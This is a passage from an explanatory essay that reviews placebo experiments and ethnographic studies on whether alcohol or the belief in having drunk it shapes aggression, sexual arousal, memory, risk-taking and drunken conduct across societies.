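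The balanced-design column allows the same calculation as for rudeness. Believing they had drunk alcohol changed aggression by −0.13 among people who drank tonic and by about 0.08 (0.14 − 0.06) among people who drank alcohol, so the average effect of belief is close to zero. Alcohol itself raised aggression by 0.06 in people who thought they had drunk tonic and by 0.31 in people who thought they had drunk alcohol, an average of about 0.19. Bushman and Cooper suggest that alcohol may cause aggression only when the drug and the belief occur together. The belief could, for example, give a man a reason to read his dizziness as drunkenness. However, the intervals for 0.06 and 0.31 overlap a great deal, so the pattern may be due to chance.

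The deceptions were also poor. In three of the four antiplacebo studies, and in ten of the thirteen placebo studies that checked, participants' answers about their drinks depended on what they had really drunk.

Lang and his colleagues' experiment is not among these 30 because its participants were heavy drinkers. Bushman and Cooper analysed it separately with five other balanced-design experiments on heavy drinkers. None of the four comparisons showed a reliable difference, and on average the placebo men were less aggressive than the controls, so the 1975 result did not hold up among heavy drinkers.

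### Experimenters who knew who was drunk

The averages for alcohol also have a weakness, because they include experiments in which the staff knew who had drunk it. Drinkers in those experiments were 0.46 more aggressive than controls, but drinkers were slightly less aggressive than controls, by 0.13, in experiments where the staff did not know. The difference between alcohol and placebo was also smaller when the staff did not know, at 0.28 rather than 0.76.

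An experimenter who knows that a man is drunk may speak to him more warily or let him get away with a little more, and the man may respond to that. The experimenter's expectations could therefore account for part of the apparent effect of alcohol. The 0.28 is a safer estimate of the drug's effect than the headline figure of 0.61.

Drinkers also differed from controls by 0.61 when they could pay attention to their sensations while drinking, and not at all when something distracted them. This might mean that alcohol makes people aggressive partly because they notice that they are drunk, but the experiments also differed in other ways. When Bushman and Cooper considered the features together, only whether the experimenter knew and whether the participant could choose a non-aggressive response still helped to predict the difference between drinkers and controls.

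### Hot sauce in Grenoble

The best recent evidence for a belief effect comes from outside the laboratory experiments that used shocks. In *A message in a bottle*, Bègue, Subra and colleagues (2008) thought earlier experimenters had missed the effect because so many participants saw through the deception. They set up a fake company called Stat-Food, with posters, a logo and hostesses, and advertised for men in the Grenoble area to taste energy food. They analysed data from 116 men aged 18 to 45.

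Each man drank three cold fruit cocktails. A third of the men got no alcohol, a third got a moderate dose meant to produce a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05 per cent, and a third got a high dose meant to produce 0.1 per cent. Each third was split into three groups, making nine in all. One group was told that the drinks contained no alcohol, one that they contained the equivalent of two or three glasses of vodka, and one that they contained the equivalent of five or six.

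A confederate then acted rudely to make the participant dislike him. He had already sworn when they met, and now he kicked the leg of the participant's chair, shouted that the mashed potato would blow his head off, and slammed the door. The participant found that the man had loaded his mash with hot sauce and salt. When it was the participant's turn to season the rude man's portion, a second confederate said that he would take revenge if he were the participant. The participant then had five minutes behind a screen with 50 small doses of Tabasco and 80 of salt, and the researchers counted how many he used.

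The more alcohol the men thought they had drunk, the more sauce and salt they used, while the amount they had actually drunk made no detectable difference. They were probably not putting on an act for the experimenter, because they had no reason to connect the test with alcohol and believed that nobody could see them. On average, they used nearly six doses of Tabasco but later admitted to fewer than four, which suggests they thought their revenge reflected badly on them.

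The belief effect was only just statistically significant (*p* < .05). A rough calculation from the published statistics puts the difference between men told "none" and men told "five or six vodkas" at a little under half a standard deviation, with a margin of error that extends almost to no difference.

The failure to find an effect of alcohol is even weaker evidence. With about 39 men at each dose, the standard error for comparing the highest dose with none is about 0.23. Bushman and Cooper's estimate for the combined effect of alcohol and belief is 0.25, so an effect of that size could easily have gone undetected.

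### Were the doses high enough, and did the men believe the lies?

The strong cocktails contained two ounces of pure alcohol. For a man of the median weight, 75 kilograms, that is about 0.6 grams per kilogram if the researchers meant fluid ounces and about 0.75 if they meant ounces of weight. *Intoxicated aggression*, a review of research on dose, reports that experiments have shown a significant increase in aggression at 0.75 grams per kilogram and above. Bègue and colleagues' highest dose was therefore at or below the bottom of that range, and two thirds of their men had much less alcohol or none. The researchers calculated each man's alcohol level from his weight and did not measure it when he seasoned the potato.

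They suggest that some men may already have been sobering up, since alcohol seems to increase aggression mainly while its level in the blood is rising. But they also say that this level usually peaks 45 to 60 minutes after drinking, and the men were tested after 37 minutes on average, so for most of them it should still have been rising.

They also suggest that the provocation and encouragement were so strong that sober men wanted revenge as much as drunk ones. An experiment by Taylor and Sears, which Bushman and Cooper describe, makes this doubtful. People who had drunk alcohol were no more aggressive than the placebo group when nobody urged them on, but the difference rose to 0.12 under mild pressure and 0.31 under strong pressure.

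The deceptions seem to have worked well. The researchers told the antiplacebo men that the cocktail was a new product for people who like the taste of alcohol but want to avoid drinking it, which explained why it tasted alcoholic. They also used loud music and small tasks to distract the men from how they felt. Only two men in the antiplacebo groups and four in the placebo groups suspected that the drink was not what the staff had said. In Colloff and Flowe's experiment, by contrast, 69 per cent of the antiplacebo women did not believe the lie.

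The difference is large enough to raise doubts about how the researchers questioned the men. An experimenter posing as the company's manager asked them between two and six hours later, when the alcohol had largely worn off, and pretended not to know what each man had drunk. This removed the pressure to agree with the person who had served the drinks. But a man giving the company feedback on its cocktail may have repeated what the hostess told him, even if he had felt drunk. If more men realised they had been lied to than said so, the true effect of belief was probably larger than the researchers measured, unless suspicion also made the men cautious.

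### What newer studies of dose add

Reviewers have mostly concluded that alcohol itself increases aggression more than the belief that one has drunk it. Abbey, Zawacki and colleagues (2001), in *Alcohol and Sexual Assault*, judged from balanced-design research that alcohol's effect on aggression is mainly pharmacological. Exum concluded in 2006 that expectancy has "a negligible effect on aggression", a conclusion that Bègue and colleagues set out to challenge.

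More recent work has strengthened the case that drinking increases aggression. *The Proximal Effects of Acute Alcohol Consumption on Male-to-Female Aggression* (2016) combined 22 experiments and found that alcohol increased men's aggression towards women by 0.36 of a standard deviation. Bushman and Cooper had found a somewhat smaller effect, 0.25, for aggression between men. They had also noticed a similar tendency towards greater aggression against women in a handful of studies, and thought alcohol might either weaken a man's inhibition against hurting a woman or give him an excuse for it. The 2016 average is consistent with both explanations.

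There is less evidence on aggression by women. *The Proximal Effects of Acute Alcohol Use on Female Aggression* (Crane, Licata and colleagues, 2017) notes that experimenters have largely studied men. *Aggression in Women* reports that two older meta-analyses found a significant effect of alcohol in men but not in women, and that neither had enough data on women to settle the question.

Duke, Giancola and colleagues (2011), in *Alcohol Dose and Aggression*, tested 95 men and 92 women on six doses, from none to one gram per kilogram. Aggression, again measured by shocks to an opponent, rose steadily with the dose in both sexes. The experiment doesn't show why, because either the drug or the belief that one has drunk could produce a steady rise. Someone who has had five drinks feels drunker than someone who has had two, and may think he has more of an excuse.

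Alcohol may also make people more aggressive by dulling pain. Neuroscience News' *How Alcohol Increases Pain Tolerance, and Aggression* describes two experiments, with 543 and 327 heavy social drinkers, in which people drank alcohol or a placebo, reported when electric shocks became painful, and then gave shocks to an opponent. Dolan (2025), in *Alcohol’s impact on pain and aggression*, reports the researchers' suggestion that drinkers may be more aggressive partly because they feel less pain themselves. This effect would be pharmacological and would not require a hidden impulse. It would also make the shock experiments harder to interpret, because a man who barely feels a shock may choose a stronger one for his opponent without meaning to hurt him more than a sober man would.

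Drinking habits also matter, though researchers disagree about how. Alcohol had no reliable effect on aggression in the experiments on heavy drinkers that Bushman and Cooper pooled, perhaps because these men tolerate it better. But *Revisiting the alcohol-aggression link* (2024) found that a given rise in breath alcohol increased aggression more in heavier drinkers than in light ones.

### How large could the belief effect be?

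Alcohol very probably has some effect of its own, apart from belief. If it had none, the difference of 0.31 between the alcohol and placebo groups in the balanced designs would have to come from placebo participants who saw through the deception and behaved as sober people do. If half of them did, believing one had drunk would have to raise aggression by 0.62, and the half who were still deceived would raise the placebo group's average to 0.31 above that of the controls. The placebo group actually averaged 0.13 below the controls, and the interval's upper limit is 0.10 above them. To stay within that limit, about three quarters of the placebo participants would have had to see through the deception. This is possible, since Bègue and colleagues cite suspicion rates of 60 or even 90 per cent in some experiments, but Colloff and Flowe's figure for their placebo group was only 27 per cent.

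The upper limit for the effect of belief is 0.29, based on all six studies that compared placebo with control. If 27 per cent of the placebo participants in those studies did not believe they had drunk alcohol, the limit rises to about 0.40. The most likely value is much lower, perhaps between zero and 0.2. The Grenoble estimate is higher but uncertain enough to be compatible with that range. Even an effect of 0.1 would matter, because the combined effect of alcohol and belief is only about 0.25 in these experiments.

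Failed deception explains why the estimates are so vague, and why Gustafson's balanced-design experiment could not isolate the drug's effect. Dose may help explain why alcohol had no visible effect in Grenoble. Neither failed deception nor dose explains why Zeichner and Lang's group got opposite results with the same amount of alcohol.

The setting is a better candidate, particularly whether the victim can retaliate. Bushman and Cooper found that alcohol increased aggression relative to placebo with an effect size of 0.69 when the opponent could retaliate, but only 0.13 when he could not. The learner in the 1975 experiment was passive, and the men in Grenoble thought they would never meet the rude man again. Both experiments that favour belief therefore used a situation in which alcohol usually has little effect on aggression.

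A man whose opponent can shock him back has a reason to be careful, which alcohol may make him overlook. He has less reason to be careful when the victim is helpless, so alcohol may change his behaviour less. *Alcohol and social behavior I* reports the same pattern across 34 studies of 12 kinds of social behaviour. When people had strong reasons both to act and to hold back, drinkers behaved one standard deviation more extremely than sober people. In other situations, the difference was a tenth of a standard deviation. Expectations about alcohol did not explain this pattern.

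Social norms can also cancel alcohol's effect on aggression. In an experiment by Jeavons and Taylor, drinkers were 0.93 more aggressive than the placebo group when the researchers left the level of shock up to them, but no more aggressive when the norm was to give low shocks. The drinkers given this norm were able to follow it even though they had as much alcohol in their blood as the other drinkers.

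The evidence that the setting explains the difference comes mostly from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways. Giancola also notes that some researchers doubt whether we can learn much about real violence from laboratory tasks of this kind. A fairer test would be a balanced-design experiment in which some victims could retaliate and others could not. If the setting is the explanation, alcohol should matter more than belief when the victim can retaliate, and much less when the victim cannot.

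## Does the belief change sexual arousal, risk-taking or memory?

Sexual arousal seems a better place to look for a belief effect than aggression, because nobody gets hurt and many people think alcohol is an aphrodisiac. Researchers can also use a gauge to measure changes in the size of a man's penis instead of relying on what he tells them. The best-known experiment found that men became more aroused when they believed they had drunk alcohol. Later experiments on men found this less reliably, and researchers have found no such effect in women.

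### Men watching erotic films

In 1976 Wilson and Lawson used the balanced design to study sexual arousal in men. After their drinks, the men watched a film of heterosexual sex, then one of homosexual sex. The dose was low, with an alcohol concentration of 0.04 per cent according to Oxford University Press.

The two groups who thought they had drunk alcohol became more aroused than the two who thought they had not. Their peak response was larger for both films, and their average response was larger for the homosexual one, according to *Alcohol and Male Sexual Arousal* (Hall, 1985), a McGill University thesis that reviews these experiments. Alcohol itself had no significant effect on any measure, whether or not the men believed they had drunk it. The men's reports of their arousal tended to agree with the gauge.

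Oxford University Press presents this to students as a self-fulfilling prophecy, but Wilson and Lawson had doubts about that explanation. Of the men who were told they had alcohol, 60 per cent predicted that they would not respond to the homosexual film, but many of them did. Wilson and Lawson suggested that these men attributed their arousal to the drink instead of to themselves, and so had less reason to suppress it. Their predictions don't rule out a self-fulfilling prophecy, though, because a man can expect alcohol to make him more excitable in general and still be wrong about a particular film.

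The homosexual film always came second, so some arousal may have carried over from the first. Wilson and Lawson repeated the analysis without eight men whose arousal had not subsided, and belief was still the only factor with a significant effect. Carry-over might explain why belief made more difference during the second film, but not why the groups differed at all, since everybody saw the films in the same order.

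The gauge also doesn't fully rule out experimenter demand. In another 1976 experiment, Rubin and Henson asked men to produce an erection by fantasy alone, and found that a high dose of alcohol made this more difficult. A sober man who wants to please the experimenter can presumably also use fantasy to increase his arousal during a film.

### Guilt and disapproved material

Later experimenters mostly found a belief effect only in some men or for some material. In 1978 Briddell and colleagues gave men beer or a non-alcoholic substitute and played them recordings of consensual sex, a rape and a sadistic assault. Believing they had drunk alcohol increased the men's response to the two violent recordings but did not significantly change their response to consensual sex. Only the men who thought they were sober responded less to the rape than to the consensual recording.

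Barbaree and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 32 male graduate students and got a different result. Neither alcohol nor belief changed the men's overall arousal. As the session went on, men who had drunk no alcohol distinguished more sharply between rape and consensual sex, even if they believed they had drunk it. Men who had drunk alcohol did not. The dose was higher than Briddell's, which may be why alcohol had more effect, but it also made the deception fail in the antiplacebo group.

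Lang, who had run the 1975 shock experiment, and his colleagues used a questionnaire to sort 72 male undergraduates into high, moderate and low guilt about sex. The men rated erotic slides while the researchers timed how long they looked at each. Men with high guilt who thought they had drunk alcohol looked longer as the slides became more explicit, but those who thought they had drunk tonic did not. The men didn't know they were being timed, so they had little reason to put on an act.

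If Lang and his colleagues split the men evenly, though, this comparison involved only twelve men told they were drinking alcohol and twelve told they were drinking tonic. Lansky and Wilson then tested 48 men and found that believing they had drunk alcohol had no effect on viewing time. The belief did increase the men's physical response to erotic recordings, mainly among those high in guilt. Lansky and Wilson thought viewing time had not changed because their guiltiest men were only about as guilty as Lang's middle group.

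Other experiments found no belief effect. McCarty and colleagues showed slides to men and women, and the people who reported the strongest arousal had drunk alcohol without knowing it. Hall played erotic recordings to 40 men. They felt more aroused while their blood alcohol was rising than while it was falling, but believing they had drunk alcohol made no difference. With about 20 men in each belief group, the standard error of the comparison is roughly 0.32 of a standard deviation, so Hall could easily have missed a medium-sized effect.

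The belief plausibly matters most when a man is ashamed of his arousal. But the studies that support this explanation are small, and researchers developed it partly because later experiments failed to find the simple effect.

### Women's reports and women's bodies

A simple expectancy explanation does not fit the results for women. Norris (1994), in *Alcohol and Female Sexuality*, reports that about half of the women and half of the men surveyed believed that alcohol enhances or disinhibits sexual behaviour. If people respond as they expect to, women who think they have drunk alcohol should become more aroused, as men did in 1976. But the balanced-design experiments that Norris reviews found no such effect in women. In Wilson and Lawson's experiment on women, alcohol affected arousal but believing they had drunk it did not.

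As women's blood alcohol rose, blood flow to the vagina fell and orgasm took longer or became less intense, yet the women reported feeling more aroused. But men's reports of arousal matched their physical responses.

This is also awkward for the disinhibition account. If alcohol released a sexual response that restraint had been holding back, we would expect the body to respond more, not less. Alcohol might release desire while separately dulling the physical response, but then physical measurements couldn't show whether anything was released.

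Expectation might still explain the women's reports. If they could tell they had drunk a lot, they may have interpreted their warmth and light-headedness as arousal because they expected alcohol to arouse them. Balanced-design experiments use low doses, so they would probably miss this effect.

In another explanation Norris describes, women may be too conflicted about sex for the belief that they have drunk alcohol to make a difference alone, because they face more social disapproval for showing sexual pleasure and risk pregnancy. Higher doses of alcohol might weaken the conflict and let them feel more aroused. Norris finds this appealing but notes that nobody had tested it thoroughly. It also fits badly with the research on guilt, in which belief had the largest effect on the most conflicted men. It would have to explain why conflict strengthens the effect in men but prevents it in women.

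There were few of these studies, and most of the women in them were young and fairly liberal about sex. A later review of placebo experiments on women concluded that belief effects are "limited to a few domains" (summarised in *Understanding alcohol expectancy effects*, 2006).

Believing that one has drunk alcohol may affect anxiety. In *Effects of alcohol on social anxiety in women*, 32 women talked to a man who was secretly working for the experimenter. Those who thought they had drunk alcohol showed more physiological arousal and seemed more anxious, although people usually hope a drink will relax them. Perhaps they worried about making fools of themselves in front of a stranger and watched their own behaviour more closely.

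### Which behaviour depends on belief?

In a 1986 meta-analysis, Hull and Bond examined the effects of alcohol and of believing one has drunk it. According to Assefi and Garry's summary, belief changed social behaviour but not performance on tasks such as reaction-time tests or remembering lists of words. Lang had noticed the same contrast in his review for the 1981 conference.

Marlatt and Rohsenow had already suggested that belief matters most for things people want to do but normally avoid because others disapprove, since drinking gives them an excuse. Hull and Bond found that the effect extended beyond "relatively deviant social behaviors" to things people merely keep in check, such as bursts of laughter.

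Aggression fits this pattern poorly. The urge to hurt someone is among those people restrain most, yet believing they have drunk alcohol seems to have little effect on their aggression. This may be because most participants had no wish to give a stranger electric shocks, and so had no use for an excuse. But researchers could explain any missing belief effect this way unless they measure beforehand what people want to do and how much they hold back.

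### A shoplifter and a misleading story

Assefi and Garry tested whether the distinction between social behaviour and skill also applies within memory. Remembering what one saw is mostly a skill, while accepting somebody else's mistaken account of it is partly social. Earlier experiments had shown that people are more easily misled by a source they find credible or powerful. If belief affects only social behaviour, people who think they are drinking alcohol should be easier to mislead but no worse at remembering.

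The researchers tested 148 undergraduates, in groups, in a room set up as a bar. A volunteer from each group drew a rigged envelope that said either "tonic" or "vodka and tonic". Everyone got plain tonic. For the vodka groups, the researchers used the usual vodka bottles and scented glasses, and weighed each person, supposedly to work out the dose.

After 19 minutes of drinking and watching an action film, the students saw slides of a man stealing from a bookshop. They did puzzles for 12 minutes and then read a 541-word account of the theft that gave wrong details for four of eight important items, so a white candle might be described as yellow. After a few more minutes of puzzles, they took a test in which they chose between what the slides had shown and an alternative. They were told to rely on the slides, not the account.

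The researchers kept the results of 117 students; an equipment failure caused most of the exclusions. Students who thought they had drunk vodka were more swayed by the wrong details in the account (*F*(1, 115) = 4.20, *p* = .04), but the two groups did equally well on items without misleading details. Those who thought they had drunk vodka were also more confident in their answers on both kinds of item.

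The effect is uncertain. The published test implies that the groups differed by about 0.38 of a standard deviation in how far they were misled, with a plausible range from almost zero to about 0.75. That range may be too narrow, because everyone in a session heard the same story about the drinks and one talkative or sceptical student could have influenced several others. The results may therefore be less precise than those of 117 people tested separately.

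Students who thought they were drunk were more confident, which counts against the explanation that they trusted the written account because they distrusted their own memories. Assefi and Garry suggest that the belief made students more willing to go along with the experimenters' suggestions but did not impair their memories. The equal scores on the other items support this. If they are right, this effect has nothing to do with forbidden pleasure, because the students had no obvious wish to get the colour of a candle wrong.

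### Risk and restraint

Alcohol might lead drinkers to take risks by making a bad outcome seem less likely or by making it matter less to them. Tsurugizawa, Tokuda and colleagues (2016), in *Pharmacological and Expectancy Effects of a Low Amount of Alcohol Drinking*, measured both in 75 students. One group drank roughly a small glass of red wine, intended to raise their alcohol concentration to 0.02 per cent. A placebo group drank wine-flavoured grape juice beside an open bottle of real wine, and a control group knew that its juice contained no alcohol. The students then drew lines to show how likely various chances of winning or losing money felt, and how good or bad it would be to win or lose different sums.

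Wine and placebo both made small sums matter less, but neither changed how likely the wins and losses seemed. The placebo group gave lower ratings than the controls to 10,000 and 20,000 yen (about 100 and 200 dollars), and the wine group gave lower ratings to sums up to 50,000 yen. It's hard to say how this would affect a gambler, because the ratings covered gains and losses together, and caring less about a small loss makes a bet more attractive while caring less about a small gain makes it less attractive.

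Tsurugizawa and colleagues conclude that at this dose belief could matter more than alcohol, because the way ratings rose with the size of the sum differed significantly from the controls' only in the placebo group. This is weak support, because the wine group also believed it was drinking wine, so its ratings should have changed in the same way unless the alcohol cancelled the effect. The money was also imaginary, and nobody had to place a bet.

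Outside the laboratory, people often take risks in groups, where friends can dare each other or talk each other out of things. In most laboratory studies of alcohol, people drink alone, so the results are a poor guide to how groups of drinkers will behave.

Restraint is easier to test in individuals. In *Moderate acute alcohol use impairs intentional inhibition rather than stimulus-driven inhibition* (2020), Liu and colleagues compared people given vodka and orange juice, people given a placebo and people who knowingly drank water. They analysed 106 people, mostly students, after excluding three from the placebo group who hadn't believed they were drinking alcohol. The vodka group's alcohol concentration averaged about 0.04 per cent.

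The participants used a computer mouse to follow a bottle drifting across a screen. After a star appeared, they could stop whenever they felt the urge during the next 20 seconds. Those who kept going earned 60 points, worth a few cents. Those who stopped earned fewer points but got a ticket for a later lottery for a €10 voucher. Alcohol reduced the rate at which people stopped by about 32 per cent (margin of error 24 to 39 per cent). The placebo and control groups stopped at almost the same rate, so belief alone seems to have made little difference.

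Alcohol did not generally impair people's ability to stop on a signal, and women who had drunk alcohol stopped slightly faster than women who had not. Liu and colleagues note that nearly half of earlier studies using this kind of test also found no overall effect of alcohol.

The bottle experiment is good evidence that alcohol itself affects people's decisions to stop, but it doesn't show that alcohol releases impulses. A drinker may have kept following the bottle because that was the main task and alcohol had narrowed his attention to it, or because he preferred points now to a prize later. The alcohol group's estimates of how much they had drunk were also nearly twice the placebo group's, so a stronger belief that they had been drinking may account for part of the difference.

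Experiments on sexual restraint give less consistent results. In 1984 Wilson and Niaura told 22 men to suppress their arousal as hard as they could while listening to an erotic recording. Men who had drunk alcohol became aroused sooner, whatever they believed they had drunk, though their average arousal was no greater. Hall finds it remarkable that such a small experiment detected an effect at so low a dose. Rubin and Henson had concluded that alcohol does not impair the ability to suppress arousal, but they had always asked men to do so on their second viewing of a film, when the film was probably less exciting.

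Abrams and Wilson tested patience. They showed 50 male undergraduates 45 seconds of an erotic film and offered them another minute of it for every five minutes they were willing to wait. The researchers expected men who thought they had drunk alcohol to give in sooner, but these men waited longer. How much alcohol they had actually drunk made no difference. Abrams and Wilson then argued that the long wait also showed weak self-control, because the men were indulging in more of the film. Hall replied that the men reported being in a better mood, which might have made waiting easier. If both short and long waits count as weak self-control, the experiment could not test whether the belief weakens it.

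The table compares the effect of belief across these outcomes, with the taste test and the aggression experiments included for comparison.

| Outcome | Effect of belief | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How much people drink when they think the glass contains alcohol | Clear | The 1973 taste test and a direct replication |
| Men's sexual arousal | Mixed | Found in 1976, then mainly in guilty men or for disapproved material, and sometimes not at all |
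| Memory | Mixed | One experiment: people were easier to mislead but otherwise just as accurate |
| Judgements about risk | Mixed | One experiment: small sums mattered less, but the odds seemed the same |
| Aggression | Weak | Probably between zero and 0.2 of a standard deviation |
| Women's sexual arousal | Weak | No effect found, in a few studies |
| Stopping by one's own decision | Weak | Placebo and control groups nearly the same |

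## Do people in different societies behave differently when drunk?

Experimenters can deceive people about whether they are drinking alcohol only when the amount is small, so the balanced placebo design is little help in explaining how people behave when they are very drunk. Ethnographers, who live among the people they study, have watched drinkers who could no longer stand, but they cannot separate the effects of alcohol from the effects of belief, because the drinkers knew they were drinking alcohol. However, beliefs about drunkenness differ between societies, so if people learn how to behave when drunk, their behaviour should differ too.

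In *Drunken comportment*, MacAndrew and Edgerton (1969) gathered observations of drunken behaviour from around the world to challenge the disinhibition account. They reasoned that if alcohol chemically removes restraint, it should do so in every society. Yet in some societies people get very drunk and cause no trouble. In others, drunken conduct has changed over the years or varies with the occasion, although the drinkers' bodies are the same. Even people who behave wildly when drunk follow certain rules, so they can't have lost all restraint. MacAndrew and Edgerton concluded that people learn from their society how to behave when drunk, and that many societies treat drunkenness as a "time out", in which people may do things that others would not normally forgive.

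### Heavy drinking without fights

The best-known peaceful drinkers are the Camba of eastern Bolivia. Hague reports in *The tippling point* that Dwight Heath spent his weekends drinking with them in 1956, when he was a Yale graduate student. Mandelbaum's *Alcohol and Culture* (1965) draws on Heath's research. The Camba drank an undiluted cane spirit that was 89 per cent alcohol, more than twice the strength of ordinary vodka. Most of the men took part in bouts that could last a whole weekend. A man might pass out several times, quickly drinking himself into a stupor again each time he woke.

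Heath saw no fights when the Camba drank. *Alcohol and Society* (Peele and Brodsky, 1996) quotes a later paper in which he reports no verbal or sexual aggression, no damage to property, and no drunken killings or suicides. He found them cordial and at ease with each other when they drank, which was rare at other times. Peele and Brodsky wrote the pamphlet for the Wine Institute, which had an interest in showing that drinking can be harmless, but the description is Heath's own.

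A low dose can't explain why the Camba stayed calm, because a man who drinks until he passes out has had far more than any laboratory would give him. Speed might explain some of it, since someone who drinks 89 per cent spirit may pass out too quickly to have much time to quarrel. But Heath also described long spells of pleasant conversation, so the drinkers were evidently awake for a good part of the weekend.

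The Camba became more sociable when they drank. One tentative explanation of their drinking is that it lets people who mistrust each other control how they mix. A defender of the disinhibition account could say that alcohol released a wish for company that mistrust had been holding back. The Camba are therefore strong evidence that heavy drinking need not make people aggressive, but weaker evidence that it leaves inhibitions intact.

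The Camba may also react differently to alcohol for biological reasons. MacAndrew and Edgerton assumed that alcohol acts on all peoples alike. They tried to rule out a genetic explanation by presenting drinkers on Ifaluk, an atoll in the Caroline Islands of Micronesia, as unlike those on similar atolls nearby. Genes are unlikely to explain such a difference between closely related islanders. But Marshall, whose review of the anthropology appears in Room and Collins, replied that the historical and ethnographic evidence does not support this contrast. He still suspected that biology mattered little, since one person's drunken conduct can vary so much.

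### The same people on different occasions

*Fringe drinking culture* describes one of MacAndrew and Edgerton's cases, the Papago of Arizona and northern Mexico, who now call themselves the Tohono O'odham. At their traditional ceremonies they drank cactus wine until they were "falling-down drunk", but remained peaceful and good-tempered. Whisky arrived later, along with different ideas about drinking. A 1949 study cited by Mandelbaum found that drink frequently set off hostility among the Papago.

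We would expect this change over time if people learn how to be drunk, but the drink changed along with the ideas about it. Whisky is much stronger than wine and can raise blood alcohol faster, which may have made fights more likely. The Papago's lives had also changed in other ways.

Ruth Bunzel made a cleaner comparison in Chichicastenango, a town in Guatemala, because she watched the same men drink in different places during the same period. At ceremonies they sometimes got so drunk that they needed help walking, but they kept their dignity and carried out their duties. In the dance halls and liquor shops, drinkers wept, quarrelled and were openly sexual. Moderation therefore doesn't explain the men's good conduct at ceremonies, though the attention account still might.

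Marshall found a similar contrast between younger and older men on Truk (now Chuuk), in Micronesia. Young men there sat in a circle and passed round a cup of gin or home brew. Their neighbours counted a man as drunk after one drink, and thought drunks were crazy and unable to understand what anyone said. Several times, Marshall saw a young man stay out of the circle, come in for perhaps a single drink, and then attack somebody or go down to the village to make trouble. By their mid-thirties the same men drank about as much as before but no longer brawled, because people ridiculed a mature man who behaved like a youth.

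Ageing could explain part of this. Men might become less inclined to fight as they get older, whether or not they drink, and years of drinking might make them more tolerant of alcohol. But ageing doesn't explain why a young man attacks someone after one drink. Boys also learned to act drunk years before they drank. Marshall watched boys of eight to ten find empty bottles, sniff them, stagger about giving the Trukese war cry, and collapse in giggles.

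Joseph Westermeyer described the quickest change in behaviour, among the Chippewa of Minnesota. They distinguished "white drinking", in which a person behaves much as he does sober, from "Indian drinking", in which he may talk loudly and stagger after only one or two drinks. Westermeyer saw the same person do white drinking in a white bar and then Indian drinking in an Indian bar on the same evening. When Chippewa acquaintances unexpectedly met him in an Indian bar, they switched to white drinking while they talked to him. Their blood alcohol can't have fallen that quickly. These people had drunk little, though, and might not have been able to switch after ten drinks.

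### Rules that drunk people keep

Even where people forgive drunks a great deal, there are some things that drunks don't do and some people they leave alone. This observation, which is MacAndrew and Edgerton's within-limits clause, suggests that alcohol doesn't destroy restraint. A drunk man who attacks a neighbour but spares his own father has to recognise them both, remember the rule and obey it. Someone who had lost all restraint couldn't do that reliably, and would presumably insult or hit whoever annoyed him.

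Heath, in the paper that Peele and Brodsky quote, likewise wrote that in some populations drunken people are aggressive only in particular settings or towards particular kinds of drinking companion. Marshall gave an example from Chimbu, in the Papua New Guinea highlands. When a man dies in a road accident and the driver belongs to another clan, the two clans negotiate compensation. Young men who want a fight have some drinks and then insult the other clan's elders. Although they choose their targets well, Marshall added that they were not really drunk. The case therefore shows that people use drink as a pretext, but it is much weaker evidence about whether heavily drunk people keep rules.

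A partial loss of restraint could produce the same pattern. Suppose a man acts when his urge is stronger than his restraint. He has an equal urge to shove a stranger and his father-in-law, but more restraint with his father-in-law. If alcohol lowers his restraint by the same amount in both cases, he could shove the stranger but not his father-in-law.

| | Urge | Restraint when sober | After a few drinks | After many drinks |
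|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shove a stranger** | 5 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| **Shove his father-in-law** | 5 | 9 | 7 | 4 |

Suppose a man has an urge to shove both a stranger and his father-in-law, but the rule against shoving his father-in-law is stricter. When sober, he shoves neither. After a few drinks, his urge to shove the stranger outweighs his restraint, so he shoves the stranger but not his father-in-law. Alcohol has weakened his restraint towards both men, but he has not drunk enough to break the stricter rule. An ethnographer watching him might instead conclude that he had learned the limits on drunken behaviour.

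If drink has only partly removed his self-control, then as he keeps drinking he should eventually shove his father-in-law too, and people should generally break weakly guarded rules before strictly guarded ones. If he has learned a limit, he should keep to it until he is too drunk to shove anybody. A learned limit could also protect a minor taboo while allowing serious violence. That would be hard to explain by a partial loss of control unless the urge to violence was much stronger than the urge to break the taboo. To tell which explanation is right, ethnographers would have to record how much people had drunk when they broke each rule and how strictly they kept the same rules when sober.

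Other evidence that drunk people can control themselves can be read both ways. Edwin Lemert, a sociologist who worked among the Salish of the north-west coast of North America, saw drinkers sober up abruptly when they had to start a motor or steer a boat through dangerous water, and then become drunk again. They may have been performing, or the danger may have given them such a strong reason to concentrate that even weakened control was enough.

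Lemert also described how drinking rules changed on Rarotonga, where men and women used to drink home brew together at large parties. Old people told him that these parties led to adultery and illegitimate children, and that in one village a man took the lead in stopping them. Afterwards the men drank in small groups in the bush, kept fairly good control of themselves and expelled anyone who misbehaved. They may have learned a new way to be drunk. But drinking apart from women also removed a temptation, and the threat of expulsion added a penalty. Either change could have helped the men behave better even if alcohol still weakened their restraint.

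The within-limits clause is therefore a good argument against the popular idea that alcohol removes self-control entirely. Alcohol could still weaken self-control, which is all the laboratory evidence on restraint supports.

### Drunkenness as time out

To explain why so many people misbehave when they drink, MacAndrew and Edgerton argued that some societies, including their own, allow drunks a time out from the usual rules. At the 1981 conference MacAndrew called this a "bounded option" because it covers only some acts, drinkers need not use it, and other people need not accept it. He described overhearing a woman in a university cafeteria question the excuse. She asked a man what had got into him the night before, and when he said he had been pretty smashed, she asked whether that was the best he could do.

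If drunkenness is an excuse, people should sometimes pretend to be drunk, and Marshall collected reports that they do. Among the Yankton Sioux, seeming drunk at social gatherings mattered more than being drunk, and people would pretend after a little diluted alcohol. Sioux women could drink only on rare occasions, when they needed an excuse for adultery. Feigned drunkenness is good evidence that the excuse exists, because pretending would be pointless if drunkenness had no social use. But it does not show how much of real drunkenness the excuse explains, just as the fact that people pretend to be ill does not show that illness is a performance.

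Lemert doubted that people really suspend blame for drunken acts. The Salish he knew had long memories for wrongs done to them, whether the offender had been drunk or sober. They remembered a baby burned on a stove after a drunken father knocked it from its crib, and a mother whose drunken companions, they believed, had pushed her overboard at night. They were most likely to take revenge when they were drunk. Lemert suggested that many Indian groups did little about drunken violence because they had no effective way to stop it, rather than because they forgave it.

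MacAndrew replied that the book had allowed for such cases in its chapter on limits. That answer is rather too easy, because people who hold a grievance for years have only delayed their revenge on the original offender. Still, the Salish waited until they were drunk to take revenge, which suggests that drunkenness gave them some kind of licence, even if it didn't make anyone forget the offence.

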